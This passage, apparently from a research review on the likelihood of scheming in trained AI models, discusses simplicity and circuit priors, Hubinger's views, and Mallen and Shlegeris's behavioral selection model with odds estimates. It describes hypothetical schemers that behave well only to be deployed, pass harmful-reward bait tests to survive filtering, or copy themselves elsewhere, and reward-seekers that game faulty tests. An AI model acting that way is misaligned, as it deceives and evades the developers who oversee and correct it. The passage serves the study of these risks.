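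Hubinger sees more promise in limiting average time than maximum time. If a model has a reason to stop early on easy inputs, reasoning about deception would be wasted effort there. Letting a model write out its reasoning and rewarding brevity might encourage it to stop early. On hard inputs that need long reasoning anyway, scheming might still be the easiest way to do well, so a model could scheme on only some inputs.

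A circuit prior favours functions that small circuits can compute, so it penalises both storage and computation. A program can repeat one instruction many times, but a circuit without loops needs separate gates for each repetition. If a schemer's reasoning takes 1,000 extra gates, a circuit prior penalises all of them, even if a short program could describe the reasoning.

Hubinger once thought such a prior might rule out scheming, but had changed his mind by 2024. In the talk, he warns that almost all priors designed for this purpose end up favouring something like a lookup table. This can happen with circuits. If a general rule needs 10,000 gates and a lookup table needs 50 gates for each of 100 training examples, the table needs only 5,000 gates in total. A circuit prior would then favour the table, which is useless on new inputs. It is also unclear whether a neural network's own prior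 favours small circuits.

A preference for internal redundancy could also change the odds. *Simple versus Short* lists the likelihood of deceptive alignment as one of the questions that understanding such preferences better might help answer. A schemer would behave well with any of many goals, so an error in its goal needn't change its behaviour. But it reaches that behaviour through a longer chain of reasoning, and an error at any step could spoil the result. A model with the intended goal needs fewer steps but is less tolerant of errors in the goal. Which model the preference favours would depend on which of these parts could have errors and how much redundancy it would take to protect them.

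### Combining the prior with selection

The bound assumes that all the models do equally well in training. Mallen and Shlegeris drop this assumption. They describe an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. In their main example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from another model. Three kinds of motivation can earn the maximum:

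- The agent may seek reward itself, or something closely tied to gaining influence over the trained model's behaviour.
- It may scheme, wanting something that this influence would later help it achieve.
- It may have a mixture of narrower motivations, such as passing tests in one setting and pleasing the scoring model in another, which together earn the maximum.

An agent with the intended motivation may not earn the maximum reward. If a test contains a mistake, an agent that writes correct code fails it, while an agent that seeks reward writes whatever code passes.

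Mallen and Shlegeris compare their approach to Bayesian inference, in which both the prior and the evidence affect the result. When k is 20 and s is 30, scheming starts at no more than 1/1,024 as likely as the intended goal. Suppose, for illustration, that training includes 20 faulty tests and that each one halves the weight of the intended goal relative to scheming. The odds of scheming against the intended goal can then be as high as 1,024 to 1. But reward-seekers gain just as much over the intended goal, so the faulty tests don't favour schemers over reward-seekers.

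The prior matters more when comparing schemers with reward-seekers. If a pointer to reward takes r bits and the machinery for scheming takes s bits, the odds of scheming against reward-seeking are at most 2^(r−s). With r = 15 and s = 30, scheming is at most 1/32,768 as likely. Mallen and Shlegeris count the large number of long-term goals in favour of schemers, and count speed and the loss of unused circuitry against them. Under the bound, however, the number of goals cannot make schemers more likely than reward-seekers if the machinery for scheming takes more bits than the pointer to reward.

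Schemers may not earn the maximum reward. They may give up reward to copy themselves elsewhere, or mistake a trap for a real opportunity and lose influence when developers respond. But some tests can favour schemers. For example, developers might test a model by offering it high reward for harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker would accept, but a schemer that wants to be deployed has reason to refuse. If developers then discard the models that accept, schemers make up a larger share of those that remain.

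The behavioral selection model leaves out some influences on motivation. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen says the most important omission is the effect of an AI's reflection on what it wants. *Physics of RL*, which formalises some of the model's dynamics, adds that motivations may differ in how quickly they learn to earn reward. Explicit reasoning about reward might start out ineffective but still outcompete other motivations because it improves faster and carries over to new tasks.

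Developers also usually start reinforcement learning from a network that has already learned to predict text, rather than from random weights. Mallen and Shlegeris think this earlier training still strongly shapes current models. Many models probably finish reinforcement learning without adopting tricks that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* likewise traces the character of AI assistants to personas that a network learns to simulate from text, but is less confident that this will hold as later training grows. Where it does hold, the outcome depends on how much the pretrained network must change, and that network may already contain most of the parts for either kind of model. The k and s for a random program could then be very different from the quantities that decide the outcome.
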